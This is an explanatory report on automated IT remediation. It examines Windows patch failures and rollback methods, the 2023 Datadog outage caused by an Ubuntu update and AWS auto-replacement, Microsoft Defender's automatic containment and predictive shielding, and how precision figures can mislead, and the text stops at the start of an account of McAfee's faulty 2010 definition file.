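Microsoft releases Windows security updates on the second Tuesday of each month. If an update causes a fault that can't wait another month, Microsoft issues an emergency correction. *Microsoft Windows Emergency / Out-of-Band Update Coverage* (Barnett, 2026) lists corrections for faults linked to the January, March, April and July 2026 updates, and *Microsoft Releases Emergency Patch to Fix RDS Vulnerability* (Muncaster, 2026) reports one for the September update. At least five of the first nine monthly releases of 2026 therefore needed an emergency correction. The true number may be higher, because Barnett, who writes for the patching company Action1, lists only some of the corrections.

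January's update kept some people from signing in to remote desktops and made some PCs restart when their owners tried to shut them down. April's update made some domain controllers, the servers that check passwords on a company network, restart repeatedly. September's update caused problems with remote desktops, virtual machines and USB audio, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Microsoft Rushes Emergency Windows 11 Patches After Record Patch Tuesday*.

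It's much harder to find out how many machines had each fault. HotHardware's *Microsoft Issues Emergency Patch For Millions Of PCs* (2026) gives the rough number of PCs that January's correction was for, not the number that malfunctioned. TechSpot's *Microsoft rushes out emergency updates to fix a broken Windows Patch Tuesday* calls the number of affected users unknown. The shutdown fault affected only one version of Windows with a particular security feature switched on, a combination more common in companies than in homes. The figure of five releases in nine therefore can't be converted into the chance that a given laptop will fail.

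Counting only emergencies also leaves out milder faults. Microsoft's *Resolved issues* reports that the May 2026 update might fail to install on devices with too little free space on a system partition. After October's update, some database servers could leave old connections open until they piled up. ManageEngine's *Known issues in Microsoft Patches* still listed this fault on 18 November.

The monthly releases have also grown. Microsoft fixed 84 vulnerabilities in March 2026 (Petri, *Microsoft’s March 2026 Patch Tuesday Updates Fix 8 Critical Vulnerabilities*, 2026) and 974 in September (Harper, *Microsoft Issues Emergency Windows Fix After Patch Tuesday Chaos*, 2026). Microsoft (2026) said in May that larger releases were becoming the norm and that AI tools had found many of the flaws. Even if each fix is as reliable as before, a larger release is more likely to break something. For example,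 if each fix had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a serious fault, a batch of 84 would contain at least one such fault about 8 percent of the time, and a batch of 974 about 62 percent of the time. The real chance for one laptop is different because the totals span many Microsoft products and faults aren't independent.

September's fix was itself a mandatory update that installed automatically, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft issues emergency Windows 11 patch to fix Remote Desktop and audio*. It did not fix crashes on PCs with AMD graphics cards. A follow-up update can repair a bad one only on machines that can still start and download it.

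### Qualys's "below 0.1%"

Qualys reports one of the few recent figures from machines in use, "a rollback rate below 0.1%". It counts 150 million patches deployed in a year, 40 million of them autonomously, but doesn't say which total the rate refers to. The rate would mean fewer than 40,000 rollbacks if it covers only the autonomous patches, and fewer than 150,000 if it covers all patches.

Even if each patch has only a 0.1 percent chance of needing a rollback, in a year with 50 patches per laptop, about 5 percent of laptops will need at least one rollback.

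An average rollback rate can also be low even when one company has a serious failure. If 20 companies each install 50 patches a year on 10,000 laptops, that makes 10 million installations. If one company has to remove a bad patch from all its laptops and the other 19 have no trouble, the overall rate is 0.1 percent. Qualys could show whether its rollbacks were concentrated like this by publishing how many came from its worst patch and its worst-hit customer.

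Qualys deploys patches autonomously only if it rates them as reliable, so a low rollback rate among them would partly reflect that selection. The policy is sensible, but it means customers can't use the rate to predict what would happen if software installed every patch without approval.

Most importantly, a patch can fail without being rolled back. Users may put up with a broken feature until the next update fixes it. A technician may reinstall the machine or change a setting and leave the patch in place. Nobody has a reason to remove an incomplete security fix, and a computer that can't start may never carry out or report a rollback. The count could also include rollbacks of patches that hadn't failed, because Qualys's software starts a rollback automatically when it detects "drift", which could include harmless changes. On balance, the figure probably understates failures, but Qualys hasn't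 published anything that shows by how much.

Qualys' *New* (2026) names five of the patches that Qualys customers rolled back most often in 2025: the Windows updates for April, August, September and October, and a fix for Ubuntu's crash-reporting program. Qualys says its AI reliability score rated all five "Low". This is a weak test of the score, because a score that rated every patch "Low" would also pass. Qualys also doesn't say whether it gave the ratings before or after most customers had installed the patches.

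### Four ways to undo a patch

The simplest way to undo a patch is to uninstall it. Windows keeps the data it needs to rebuild the files an update replaces, so it can restore the old versions and restart. Someone then has to pause updates or block that one, or the computer will reinstall it after its next scan. Each monthly Windows update is a single package, so removing September's update to fix a sound problem also removes that month's security fixes.

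Uninstalling a patch is harder on a computer that can't start. Windows has a separate recovery environment from which a person can still remove an update or reset the machine, but patches can break these recovery tools too. Qualys reports that the October 2025 update caused problems with input devices in the recovery environment. The August 2025 updates broke the tools for resetting Windows, including the one administrators use to reset computers remotely. Microsoft released those updates on 12 August and, by Barnett's account, acknowledged the fault on 18 August and fixed it the next day.

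Windows has had quick machine recovery on by default on eligible devices since March 2026, according to Petri. The feature gets its repairs from Microsoft over the internet, so it can't help a machine whose network has also failed.

A snapshot is a record of a whole disk at one moment. To take one, the storage system marks the existing data as protected and writes later changes elsewhere, rather than copying the whole disk. Restoring the snapshot returns the disk to the protected data. This undoes every change the patch made, including ones that an uninstaller would miss, but it also undoes all other changes saved to the disk since the snapshot. If a server that records orders takes a snapshot at 2 a.m. and an administrator restores it at 9 a.m., seven hours of orders are lost unless the server kept them on a separate disk.

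Many phones and some other devices have two system partitions, separate areas of storage that can each hold a complete operating system. While the phone runs from partition A, the updater writes the new version to partition B. At the next restart the phone tries B, and it returns to A if B fails to start or pass its checks in a set number of tries. This needs no person or network connection, which makes it the best of the four methods for a machine that can't start. It helps much less with a fault that appears a week later, after B has passed its checks. The partitions also normally share the owner's photos, messages and settings, so returning to A doesn't restore those.

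Microsoft's Known Issue Rollback can undo individual changes in an update. The update includes both the old and the new code for each such change, with a setting that controls which runs. If the new code causes problems, Microsoft sends out a different setting and the device goes back to the old code, usually after a restart. Barnett notes that this works only for non-security changes. The security fixes in the same update stay active, so the rollback doesn't reopen a vulnerability, but it can't help when a security fix causes the problem. The device also has to be able to start and receive the new setting.

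### Converted data and reopened vulnerabilities

Reinstalling the old version of a program doesn't always restore its data. Suppose an update to an accounting program converts a company's invoices to a new format the first time someone opens it, and the old version can't read that format. Restoring a snapshot brings back the invoices in the old format but loses any that staff have entered since it was taken. Careful developers first release a version that can read both formats, and start writing the new one only when they no longer expect to go back. They have to release that version before the faulty update, because no rollback tool can add the ability to read both formats afterwards.

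Removing a security patch brings back a flaw that is easier to exploit than it was before the patch came out, because attackers can compare the program's files before and after the patch to find what it fixed. Microsoft's emergency updates avoid this by keeping the security fixes and correcting the fault the patch introduced, but customers have to wait for the correction.

For customers who can't wait for a working fix, Qualys' *From Patching to Eliminating Risk* (2025) describes removing the patch and isolating the machine, leaving only the network access it needs, until a fix arrives. This may suit a spare office PC, but isolating a web server cuts off its users, and the administrator may have removed the patch to avoid that. Qualys also offers protective changes to settings, which disrupt the machine's work less but are an option only if one exists for that flaw.

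Automatic rollback makes the choice between keeping a security patch and restoring the vulnerability harder to see. Removing the patch as soon as a program detects trouble treats the trouble as worse than the vulnerability, though nobody has approved that judgment for that machine.

### Datadog, 8 March 2023

Datadog sells an online service that companies use to monitor their computers. In March 2023, it ran tens of thousands of virtual machines in five regions, rented from Amazon (AWS), Google and Microsoft (Azure). The regions were not directly connected, and Datadog released changes to one region at a time, but an automatic security update took all five down within the same hour.

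*2023-03-08 incident* (Bernaille, 2023) traces the cause to a December 2020 change in systemd, a set of programs that manages most Linux machines. After the change, the part of systemd that handles network settings deleted any network rules it didn't recognise whenever it started. Datadog depended on such rules, which a separate program called Cilium added so that traffic could reach the right software on each machine.

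The change did no harm for months. When a machine starts up, systemd's network program runs before Cilium has added any rules, so there is nothing to delete. Datadog began testing Ubuntu 22.04, which had the new behaviour, in June 2022, and by March 2023 more than 90 percent of its machines ran it. The fault could appear only if the network program restarted on a machine that was already running, and nobody at Datadog had a reason to restart it.

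On 7 March, Ubuntu released a patch for a vulnerability in systemd, and installing it restarted the network program. Datadog's machines used Ubuntu's default settings, which installed security updates every day at a random time between 06:00 and 07:00 UTC. During that hour on 8 March, the patch disconnected more than 60 percent of Datadog's machines. Most of the others were unaffected because they ran an older version of Ubuntu or had last checked for updates before the patch was available.

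Datadog rolled out its own updates in stages, starting with experimental machines, then several test groups, then one small part of its smallest region, with waits of a week to a month between steps. It replaced machines with new ones instead of changing them while they ran. Ubuntu's automatic updater bypassed this process. Datadog didn't need the updater, since its own process already delivered security patches, but the updater had caused no trouble in years and nobody had switched it off.

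Longer testing might not have exposed the fault. Lê-Quôc (2023) notes in *2023-03-08 Incident* that it did not appear on new or restarted machines. Datadog's own process would have installed the same patch on new machines, where it was harmless. The damage came from applying it to machines already running, and from doing so everywhere in the same hour.

Datadog's monitoring detected a problem at 06:03. Customers couldn't use the service and had stopped receiving alerts about their own computers. Datadog monitors its systems with its own product, so its engineers also couldn't see much of what those systems were doing. de Vesine (2023) writes in *2023-03-08 incident* that the responders didn't know of any channel that could change every region at once. The responders identified the automatic updates as the trigger at 11:36, more than five and a half hours after the first machines failed.

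### Restart in one cloud, replacement in another

On Google Cloud and Azure, the disconnected machines kept running and their disks were intact. Engineers could fix them by restarting them through the cloud provider's controls, which don't depend on a machine's own network. This worked because Cilium then added its rules after systemd's network program had started. By 08:30, engineers had a working repair for the European region, which was on Google Cloud. They restarted the management systems first, then thousands of other machines in batches to avoid overloading the management systems, and had all of the region's machines back by 12:05.

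The patch stayed on the restarted machines, so a count of rollbacks like Qualys's wouldn't have included any of them.

AWS treated the same fault differently. It checks whether machines are healthy and reachable over the network, and in the groups that Datadog used, it terminates and replaces any that fail. By 08:00 it had terminated tens of thousands of machines, about 60 percent of those in Datadog's main US region, and everything on their local disks was lost.

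Automatic replacement got Datadog's web pages loading again, but it erased the data that many of its databases kept on local disks, which Datadog used because they were fast for their price. Web servers keep little data of their own, so their replacements were soon working. This looked like a success at first, and engineers concluded that the Google and Azure regions were in worse shape, an assessment that Bernaille and de Vesine call "very wrong" in *The World Blew Up But We’re All Okay*.

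Datadog had protected that data by keeping copies on several machines, which works well when machines fail one at a time. If each machine has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day, independently of the others, the chance of losing all three copies is one in a billion. If each machine's chance of failing rises to 60 percent, the chance of losing all three is about 22 percent. Many databases also stop working if they lose most of their copies, which would happen about 65 percent of the time with three copies at that failure rate. The actual layout was more complicated, but Bernaille and de Vesine report that hundreds of systems lost data or the majority of copies they needed to operate.

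A restart could have reversed the fault the patch caused, but AWS replaced the machines instead, which permanently lost their disks. Replacement is usually right for one unreachable machine, but it is far more doubtful when tens of thousands fail in the same hour, because so many failures at once suggest a common cause that a restart might fix. In the first hour AWS was terminating more than 8 percent of the region's machines every ten minutes, so a rule that paused replacement at 5 percent and called an engineer would have saved most of the disks, though it would have left the web servers down for longer. A better rule might have restarted the machines that held data and replaced the others.

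Bernaille doesn't think either cloud's behaviour is better in general. The systems that managed Datadog's AWS machines recovered without help, even though AWS had replaced many of them too, because their data was on separate network disks that survived. Whether automatic replacement restored service or lost data depended on where Datadog had stored the data.

### More automatic loops slow the recovery

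In a second post, Bernaille (2023) describes how other automatic systems then caused further problems. A new machine on AWS needed a security certificate and a network connection before it could do any work. Both required requests to AWS, which limits how many it accepts. So many new machines made requests at once that AWS refused more than 99 percent of those for network connections between 06:00 and 15:00.

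Cilium retried each refused request almost immediately. In each of the three largest groups of machines, it sent seven to eight thousand requests a minute because a bug bypassed Datadog's limit. Meanwhile another program, the autoscaler, detected waiting work and kept ordering more machines until each group reached its maximum of 6,000. Thousands of those machines had no usable network connection and sent even more requests.

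To fix this, engineers turned off the autoscaler in those groups at 12:20 and began deleting machines that couldn't connect. AWS raised its limit at 14:55, and the groups were working within half an hour. Then the service that issues certificates became overloaded as Datadog added machines to process the data that had piled up since morning. Engineers turned off autoscaling across the region at 16:31 and limited certificate requests. New machines could join normally again at 19:00.

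The European region had delays too. It reached Google's limit of 15,500 machines at 14:18 and couldn't grow again until 18:00, and three groups later ran out of network addresses for six hours. The comparison between the clouds is therefore imperfect, especially because engineers had started with Europe. But the European delays came from adding capacity after the original machines were back, while on AWS replacing machines was a large part of the problem.

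Datadog declared all services operational at 08:58 on 9 March and finished restoring historical data at 06:25 the next day, about 48 hours after the outage began. Between 500 and 750 engineers worked on the outage in shifts.

Datadog permanently lost a limited amount of customer data, according to *Failure is inevitable* by de Vesine, Thomas and Kowalewski. Datadog's software on customers' computers can resend data that doesn't arrive, but some of Datadog's servers confirmed receipt before copying the data to another machine. When one of these servers was lost, any data it hadn't yet copied was lost too, and the customer's computer didn't resend it because receipt had been confirmed. Other servers stayed online but ran out of space because the databases behind them couldn't accept data.

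### What Datadog changed

Datadog switched off Ubuntu's automatic updater, set systemd to leave network rules alone, and searched its systems for similar update channels. It still patches its machines automatically, but through its own staged process. Cilium's developers also changed their program within days so that systemd couldn't remove Cilium's rules.

Those changes deal with one trigger, and Datadog's engineers expected the next large failure to have a different one. They also asked why losing 50 to 60 percent of the machines had made the product appear completely down. One reason was that many systems showed no results until all the data was ready. This normally prevents false alarms, since half-arrived data could make it look as if a customer had lost half its computers, but during the outage it meant that customers saw no results at all.

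Datadog now saves incoming data to durable disks at the start of processing so it can replay the data after a failure. Some services can skip a backlog and show current data first. Programs wait longer between retries and try a different server, which should prevent another flood of requests. Each group of machines has its own certificate service. Engineers can override incorrect automatic responses, and they have emergency tools for when the usual repair tools depend on the failed systems. Datadog tests these measures by deliberately removing capacity.

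De Vesine and colleagues report that significant incidents affecting customers' alerts fell by 30 percent over about two years. The median time to end customer impact from incidents in Datadog's log service fell by 10 percent, and for the slowest 5 percent of incidents it fell by almost half. Datadog doesn't give the number of incidents, and it chose which products to report. Its changes were meant for severe failures, so a larger improvement in the slowest cases is expected. But ordinary incidents can't show how the company would cope with losing 60 percent of its machines again.

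## How do security tools isolate devices and disable accounts without waiting for an analyst?

Amazon's automatic replacement of Datadog's machines did lasting harm because it also destroyed their disks. Antivirus makers faced a similar problem long ago, because a program that deleted every suspicious file would sometimes delete a harmless one that nobody had copied. Most antivirus programs therefore quarantine suspicious files instead of deleting them.

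To quarantine a file, the program stops anything that is running it and moves it to a protected folder, usually scrambled so that nobody can open it by accident. The file stays on the same computer, according to Red Canary's *Response Actions for Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*. The program also records the file's original location so that it can later unscramble the file and put it back.

Email services can also quarantine messages after delivery. A link that looked harmless on arrival may later lead to a fake sign-in page, so the service keeps checking. If it finds a threat, it moves the message and its attachments out of every inbox that received them and into quarantine. This doesn't reverse any harm to people who have already clicked the link. An administrator can release a message quarantined by mistake, but services usually delete quarantined items after a few weeks, so an invoice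 that nobody misses for three months is probably gone.

Quarantine works only if there is a file or message to remove. An attacker who signs in with a stolen password and uses Windows' built-in administration tools may leave neither. To stop that attacker, security software has to restrict a device or account that an employee also needs.

### From separate alerts to one incident

The main example is automatic attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft's Defender security products. It has been on by default since at least October 2023, when Microsoft told customers they only had to connect their devices to Defender for Endpoint to use it. According to Microsoft, the software combines alerts from computers, accounts, email and online services into one incident, identifies the devices and accounts the attacker controls, and restricts them.

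Microsoft's account of an August 2023 attack on a medical research laboratory shows how the evidence builds up. At about 4 a.m. on a Friday, attackers reset the password of the default domain administrator account, which can control nearly every Windows machine in an organisation. Defender had not detected any use of that account for months. Minutes later the attackers used it to search the network for shared folders. They then opened a remote session on a database server, tried to tamper with its security software and ran tools that steal passwords.

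A real administrator might have reset the password or searched the network, but few would have a good reason to do everything on that list. Defender contained the account, and the laboratory's protected machines began blocking file-sharing connections from it. The security team then ended the attackers' sessions on two servers and disabled the account in the company directory, the central record of accounts and passwords.

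A simplified calculation shows why combining signals helps. Suppose that an attacker is behind one night-time password reset in 1,000, and that each of several warning signs is 50 times as common in attacks as in ordinary work. If the signs are independent of each other, each one multiplies the odds of an attack by 50:

odds of an attack after k signs = (1 / 999) × 50ᵏ

One sign gives a 5 percent chance of an attack, two give 71 percent and three give 99 percent. These figures assume that the signs are independent. A consultant replacing the laboratory's servers might reset an old password, scan the network and switch off security software in one evening, all for the same innocent reason. The chance of an attack would then be far below 99 percent.

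Microsoft's real models are more elaborate and include decision trees, neural networks, small language models and graph models, which represent the connections between devices and accounts. Microsoft trains them partly on its customers' past incidents. According to Microsoft's *The agentic SOC*, containment follows fixed policies, while newer language-model agents handle investigation.

Defender's options also depend on what the attacker controls. At the laboratory, the attackers worked from a computer that didn't run Defender, so Defender couldn't isolate it, but it could make every protected machine block the stolen account.

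### What each action blocks

If an attacker takes over an accountant's laptop and account, Defender has four main ways to respond, and their names are easy to confuse. The table draws on Microsoft's overview of attack disruption and *Take response actions on a device*.

| Action | What it blocks | What still works | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain the device | Traffic between the laptop and other computers that run Defender | The laptop's other connections, including the internet | Staff release it |
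| Isolate the device | Nearly all of the laptop's network traffic | Its link to the Defender service, and any exceptions the customer has set | Automatically after a set time, or earlier if staff release it |
| Contain the user | The account's network sign-ins, remote sessions and file access on computers that run Defender | The account itself, which stays active in the company directory | Automatically within five days, or earlier if staff release it |
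| Disable the user | New sign-ins that depend on the company directory | Any other account the attacker holds | Staff enable the account again |

In device containment, the other computers block connections with the contained device. It therefore works against a machine without Defender, such as an unregistered old server, but has no effect on a laptop in a café with no other company computers nearby, as trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026) points out. Isolation would work there because the laptop cuts its own connections. Microsoft began previewing automatic isolation in May 2026, only for employees' workstations that run Defender, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*.

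An attacker who controls a domain controller, one of the servers that check passwords, may re-enable a disabled account. When Defender contains a user instead, it sends the restriction to every protected machine, and each machine enforces it separately, so no single server can lift it. But containment works only on those machines and doesn't by itself lock the attacker out of the account's online mailbox, so a compromised account may need to be both disabled and contained.

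An organisation's own software can also undo an automated response. Microsoft warns that some organisations run a program that regularly checks that every current employee has an active account. During an attack, such a program could re-enable an account that Defender had just disabled.

Domain controllers need different treatment, because cutting one off can stop everybody from signing in. Defender blocks only certain ports and directions of traffic on these servers and tries to keep the sign-in service running. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* describes an attack on a manufacturer with ransomware, software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment. The attackers created two new administrator accounts and started the ransomware on a domain controller. Defender contained the stolen account they had been using, one of the new accounts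 and the device they were connecting from. This didn't stop the attackers, who signed in with the other new account and tried to encrypt other machines over the network. Defender then contained that account and partly contained the domain controller.

Isolation can be harder to lift than to order. Defender's program on the laptop always opens the connection to Microsoft's service, so a release takes effect only when the laptop next checks in, according to Red Canary's *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation*. If the laptop sends all its traffic through a company VPN, an encrypted link to the office network, isolation can also block the check-in, and the employee then has to disconnect the VPN. Some web proxies, which relay a company's internet traffic, cause the same problem. For Windows machines that stop responding, Microsoft provides a script that forces a release. The script works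 on one named device and expires after three days, and somebody has to get it onto a computer that has no network connection.

### 128 seconds at QNET

Microsoft gives a timeline of an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team. Between 08:30 and 09:22, a user opened a malicious file, probably from an email or a web page. The file started mshta.exe, a genuine Windows program, which fetched more code from the attacker's server.

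| Time | Event | Seconds since first detection |
|---|---|---|
| 09:23:20 | The fetched code runs, and two detection engines raise alerts | 0 |
| 09:25:02 | Defender links the alerts and selects isolation | 102 |
| 09:25:16 | The isolation procedure starts | 116 |
| 09:25:28 | The device loses its network connections | 128 |

Defender used about four-fifths of the time to analyze the incident and choose a response. It isolated the device because malicious code was already running there and hadn't attempted to spread. Containing only the user would have left the code able to communicate with the attacker.

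The 128 seconds start at the first alert, so they measure how fast Defender reacted and exclude the time the attack went unnoticed. On this timeline, the user opened the file at least 80 seconds, and perhaps 53 minutes, before that alert, although a list of attack techniques in the same case study puts the opening at about 09:23:20.

Microsoft observed no further malicious activity on the device and credits isolation with stopping the attack. That is plausible, because malicious code that can't reach its controller can't receive instructions or send back stolen passwords. But nobody knows what the attacker would have done next or how soon an analyst would have stepped in. This is also a single case that Microsoft chose to promote a new feature, and a company is unlikely to publish a case in which its product isolated the wrong device.

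### How often attack disruption acts

Microsoft's broader figures are less precise. *The agentic SOC* reports that tens of thousands of attacks are contained every month and that disrupting an attack such as ransomware takes three minutes on average. Cyber Security News reports about 35,000 disrupted incidents a month, with 120,000 accounts contained and 180,000 devices protected over six months. Those numbers appear to date from 2025.

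Microsoft says it protected 180,000 devices, but most of them may never have been disconnected. Containing a single account can protect hundreds of computers that the attacker might have reached with it. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how many employees' laptops were cut off.

At 35,000 a month, Defender would disrupt 210,000 incidents in six months, far more than the 120,000 accounts it contained. Unless the two figures cover different periods or products, many incidents must have ended with another action, such as disabling an account. Cyber Security News also repeats a claim that successful encryption became 300 percent less likely, which is impossible because a likelihood cannot fall by more than 100 percent.

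None of these totals comes with figures for how many customers have the feature switched on or how many have opted out. They also don't separate incidents in which an analyst would have acted a few minutes later from those in which nobody was at work, where automatic containment should help most. Microsoft also describes a June 2023 attack on an engineering company in which the attackers began on a Sunday evening and tried to encrypt machines about half an hour later.

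### Limits on a wrong containment

Before a new detector can restrict anything, Microsoft runs it in audit mode, where it monitors real activity and records what it would have acted on. Microsoft checks those records with software and expert review. Detectors that pass go to customers gradually, much like updates released in rings.

Testing a detector in audit mode takes many cases. If a detector makes n correct calls in a row, there is 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below about 3/n. Microsoft gives 99 percent precision as its minimum for containment, and supporting that figure would take about 300 correct calls in a row. A detector for a common kind of email fraud might collect those in days, but one for a rare technique might take a year, and customers would go without it in the meantime.

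Audit mode also can't show what containment would have broken. A detector may correctly identify an account that an attacker is using, but Microsoft may not know that the same account runs the customer's payroll.

Time limits partly address that problem, because if Defender wrongly contains an account and nobody notices, the restriction ends within five days. Correct containments expire on the same schedule, whether or not anyone has investigated. Microsoft warns against releasing anything before the investigation is finished, because an attacker may resume. Five days is enough to cover a weekend, but if a small company closes for two weeks in August, the restriction can end before staff return.

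Customers can exempt accounts, groups of devices and internet addresses. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against this, and the advice is sound because the accounts a company most wants to exempt, such as those of senior administrators, are often the ones attackers most want to steal. Exempting a group of devices also turns off Defender's automatic investigation and clean-up for that group.

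A less drastic option is to list programs and connections that should keep working on an isolated device. According to trackr.live, automatic isolation uses the same list as manual isolation. An old exception added for analysts' convenience could therefore give an attacker a connection out of the isolated device.

To turn off Microsoft's attack disruption altogether, a customer has to open a support case and explain why. Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)* describes a simpler choice in that company's automation software, which can isolate devices running Microsoft Defender. The administrator ticks a box to require approval before isolation, and each mode has its own time limit. Microsoft's arrangement probably keeps more customers protected, since few people will file a support case to switch off a feature they have never seen act.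 For the same reason, the number of customers with attack disruption turned on is weak evidence that they considered the risk and accepted it.

Defender logs its actions and, in a separate view still in preview, shows whether each restriction is currently active. The second view matters during a long attack because an analyst can't tell from a log entry that Defender contained an account on Monday whether the account is still contained on Wednesday.

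Staff with the right permissions can undo every automatic action. Undoing a user containment requires the Global Administrator role, one of the most powerful in a Microsoft system, which Microsoft advises companies to give to very few people. A night-shift analyst who spots a mistaken containment may therefore have to wake someone up to reverse it. The delay would be worse if many accounts lost access at once. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a SANS Institute warning that an attacker might be able to cause such a lockout.

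### Predictive shielding

An attacker with several stolen accounts can keep going if security software acts on each account only after it is misused. To address this, Microsoft announced predictive shielding in November 2025, which restricts accounts and devices that the attacker seems likely to use next. Parts of it are still in preview.

When someone signs in to a Windows computer, the computer may keep material in memory that an attacker can use to impersonate them. According to Microsoft, if Defender detects a password-stealing tool on a server, it predicts which powerful accounts the tool probably exposed, then contains those accounts even if none has done anything suspicious. It bases these predictions on the attacker's behaviour so far, records of past attacks and a map of which accounts can reach which machines.

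When a security tool acts earlier, it has weaker evidence about each account. Suppose an attacker steals five administrators' passwords from one server and would have used only one of them. Containing all five accounts stops the attack, but it also restricts four accounts the attacker would have left alone. Whether those four restrictions are mistakes depends on how the vendor defines a mistake. Microsoft could reasonably call all five containments correct, since all five passwords need changing. The four administrators might call theirs mistakes if they couldn't sign in to repair a broken server.

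Microsoft applies the same confidence principles to predictive shielding as to attack disruption. But a detector that identifies password theft with 99 percent precision can be much less precise at predicting which passwords the attacker will use.

Microsoft partly makes up for this with a milder restriction. When predictive shielding contains a user, it blocks new sessions and leaves existing ones running, so an administrator halfway through a repair can finish. A milder action justifies acting on weaker evidence. Restricting an account is worthwhile if:

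chance of abuse > cost of a needless restriction / (cost of a needless restriction + harm prevented)

If an organization would lose 1,000 hours of work to abuse of an administrator's account and 20 hours to wrongly ending all the administrator's sessions, the threshold is about 2 percent. If it would lose only 5 hours by blocking just new sessions, the threshold falls to 0.5 percent. Both thresholds are very low, and at 0.5 percent Defender would restrict 199 harmless accounts for every dangerous one. The formula also treats each account separately, so it doesn't account for the risk that restricting all ten administrators, rather than causing a nuisance by restricting one, could lock out the people who have to deal with the attack.

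Microsoft's account of an attack on a public-sector organisation in June and July 2025 covers blocking accounts both after and before attackers use them, because predictive shielding became active partway through. The attackers copied the organisation's entire password database early on and returned weeks later. Defender repeatedly blocked accounts after the attackers used them, but the attackers switched to another account each time. They also tried common passwords on many accounts and got into at least 14 servers. After Microsoft activated predictive shielding, Defender began to contain powerful accounts before the attackers could use them. The attackers broke into three more servers in search of new passwords, lost access again and stopped on 28 July.

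That sequence suggests that predictive shielding helped, but it's a before-and-after comparison within one attack. The attackers might have been running out of useful accounts by then, or might have lost interest. Microsoft doesn't say how many employees lost access.

Predictive shielding can also restrict group policy, the Windows system that administrators use to send settings to many computers at once. Microsoft describes a large educational institution where attackers used group policy to switch off Defender's protections. Defender then paused all new policies on the machines it predicted the attackers would reach. About ten minutes later, the attackers tried to send out ransomware through group policy, but it encrypted no machines that way.

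The pause protected about 85 percent of the devices from the first policy, which switched off Defender's defences, but it came too late for the rest. The attackers were also sending ransomware directly over the network from several stolen accounts, and some of it worked. Microsoft says it saved 700 devices, or 97 percent of those the attackers tried to encrypt, which would mean they encrypted about 22.

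If Defender had flagged an administrator's legitimate change as an attack, the pause would have delayed every new policy on those 700 machines, including urgent security settings. Microsoft says customers can turn the restriction off with one click, but an administrator whose new setting fails to arrive may spend time looking for a mistake in the setting before checking whether Defender is blocking it.

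## How often does automatic containment hit the wrong target?

Microsoft publishes one figure that bears directly on this question, a minimum of 99 percent "confidence" for containment. It defines confidence as precision, the share of a system's actions that were correct, so at most about one containment in a hundred should hit the wrong target. The figure describes a detector's record and doesn't mean there is a 99 percent chance that isolating a particular laptop is correct.

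Microsoft measures precision on data from its customers' networks and decides for itself which actions were correct, using machine-learning models, evidence from its various security products and the judgment of its own experts. Outsiders don't have data this good, but misleading signals can cause errors in both a detector and the models that check it. If an administrator releases a wrongly isolated laptop without reporting it, Microsoft may never learn of the mistake.

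Cyber Security News reported that Defender disrupts 35,000 incidents a month. If that number is right and the 99 percent figure applies to whole incidents, up to 350 a month could be false alarms.

### Precision and the false-positive rate

The chance that Defender leaves a healthy laptop alone depends on the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases on which a system acts. That chance can be very different from the "99 percent" figure, although the two are easy to confuse.

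Suppose a security tool monitors a large group of laptops through a million harmless device-days (one laptop on one day) and 100 attacks, and it catches 90 of the attacks. If its precision is 99 percent, meaning that 99 percent of its isolations are correct, it makes about one wrong isolation, so its false-positive rate is about one in a million. If its false-positive rate were 1 percent, it would make 10,000 wrong isolations while catching the same 90 attacks, and its precision would be below 1 percent.

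The general formula is:

precision = attacks caught / (attacks caught + harmless cases × false-positive rate)

Precision therefore depends on how common attacks are, which statisticians call the base rate. If attacks become ten times rarer and the tool stays exactly the same, its precision falls:

| | Attacks common | Attacks ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless device-days | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
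| Attacks | 100 | 10 |
| Attacks caught | 90 | 9 |
| Wrong isolations | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Precision | 99% | 91% |

The two columns could also describe two customers in the same month, a bank that criminals attack constantly and an engineering firm that they mostly ignore. An average over all customers would understate the error rate at the firm, where nearly one in ten isolations would be wrong.

The firm might not mind, because it would see very few isolations of any kind. At the false-positive rate in the table, a company with 1,000 laptops would have one wrong isolation about every three years, and a company with 100,000 would have about 33 a year. Customers can use an estimate like this for planning, but they can't calculate it from the 99 percent figure.

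Precision also leaves out the attacks a tool misses. If the tool in the example caught 45 attacks instead of 90 and made half as many mistakes, its precision would still be 99 percent.

### A salesperson's laptop and an administrator's account

A false positive counts as one mistake however much work it disrupts. Suppose a company with 2,000 employees has two wrong containments in a year. In the first, the security software isolates a salesperson's laptop for three hours, and the company loses three hours of work. In the second, it disables the account of the only domain administrator on duty just after a fault has stopped everyone from working. If the repair takes three hours longer as a result, the company loses another 6,000 hours of work.

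For the two kinds of mistake to have equal expected losses, the company would need a detector that is wrong 2,000 times less often when it acts against administrators. That means a precision of 99.9995 percent. Supporting that figure would take about 600,000 correct calls in a row, more than any detector for stolen administrator accounts is likely to make.

It would be wrong to delay automatic containment of administrator accounts until detection is highly precise, since an attacker with an administrator's account can do much more damage than one with a salesperson's. But high precision can't be the main protection against restricting these accounts by mistake. Limits on how much the software may restrict, and a quick way to reverse its actions, matter more.

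Microsoft sorts devices and accounts by role and importance, and argues that detections on critical systems are more likely to be real because those systems produce fewer harmless events. By the same base-rate calculation, if domain controllers produced only a tenth as many false alarms for each attack caught, precision would rise from 99 percent to 99.9 percent. That gain is real but tiny beside the 2,000-fold difference in harm in the example. The gain also depends on what the harmless events look like, since an administrator's routine work can resemble an attack more than an accountant's does.

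### McAfee's definition file, April 2010

Average precision, like Qualys's average rollback rate, can hide a single day with very many errors. The most damaging antivirus errors have hit many customers at once, because one faulty rule can reach every customer within hours.

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released a new definition file, the list of patterns that its software uses to recognise malicious programs. One pattern, meant to catch a virus called Wecorl, also matched svchost.exe on computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, according to US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010). Svchost.exe is a part of Windows that runs many background services. McAfee's software quarantined the file, and the computers lost their network connections and kept restarting.

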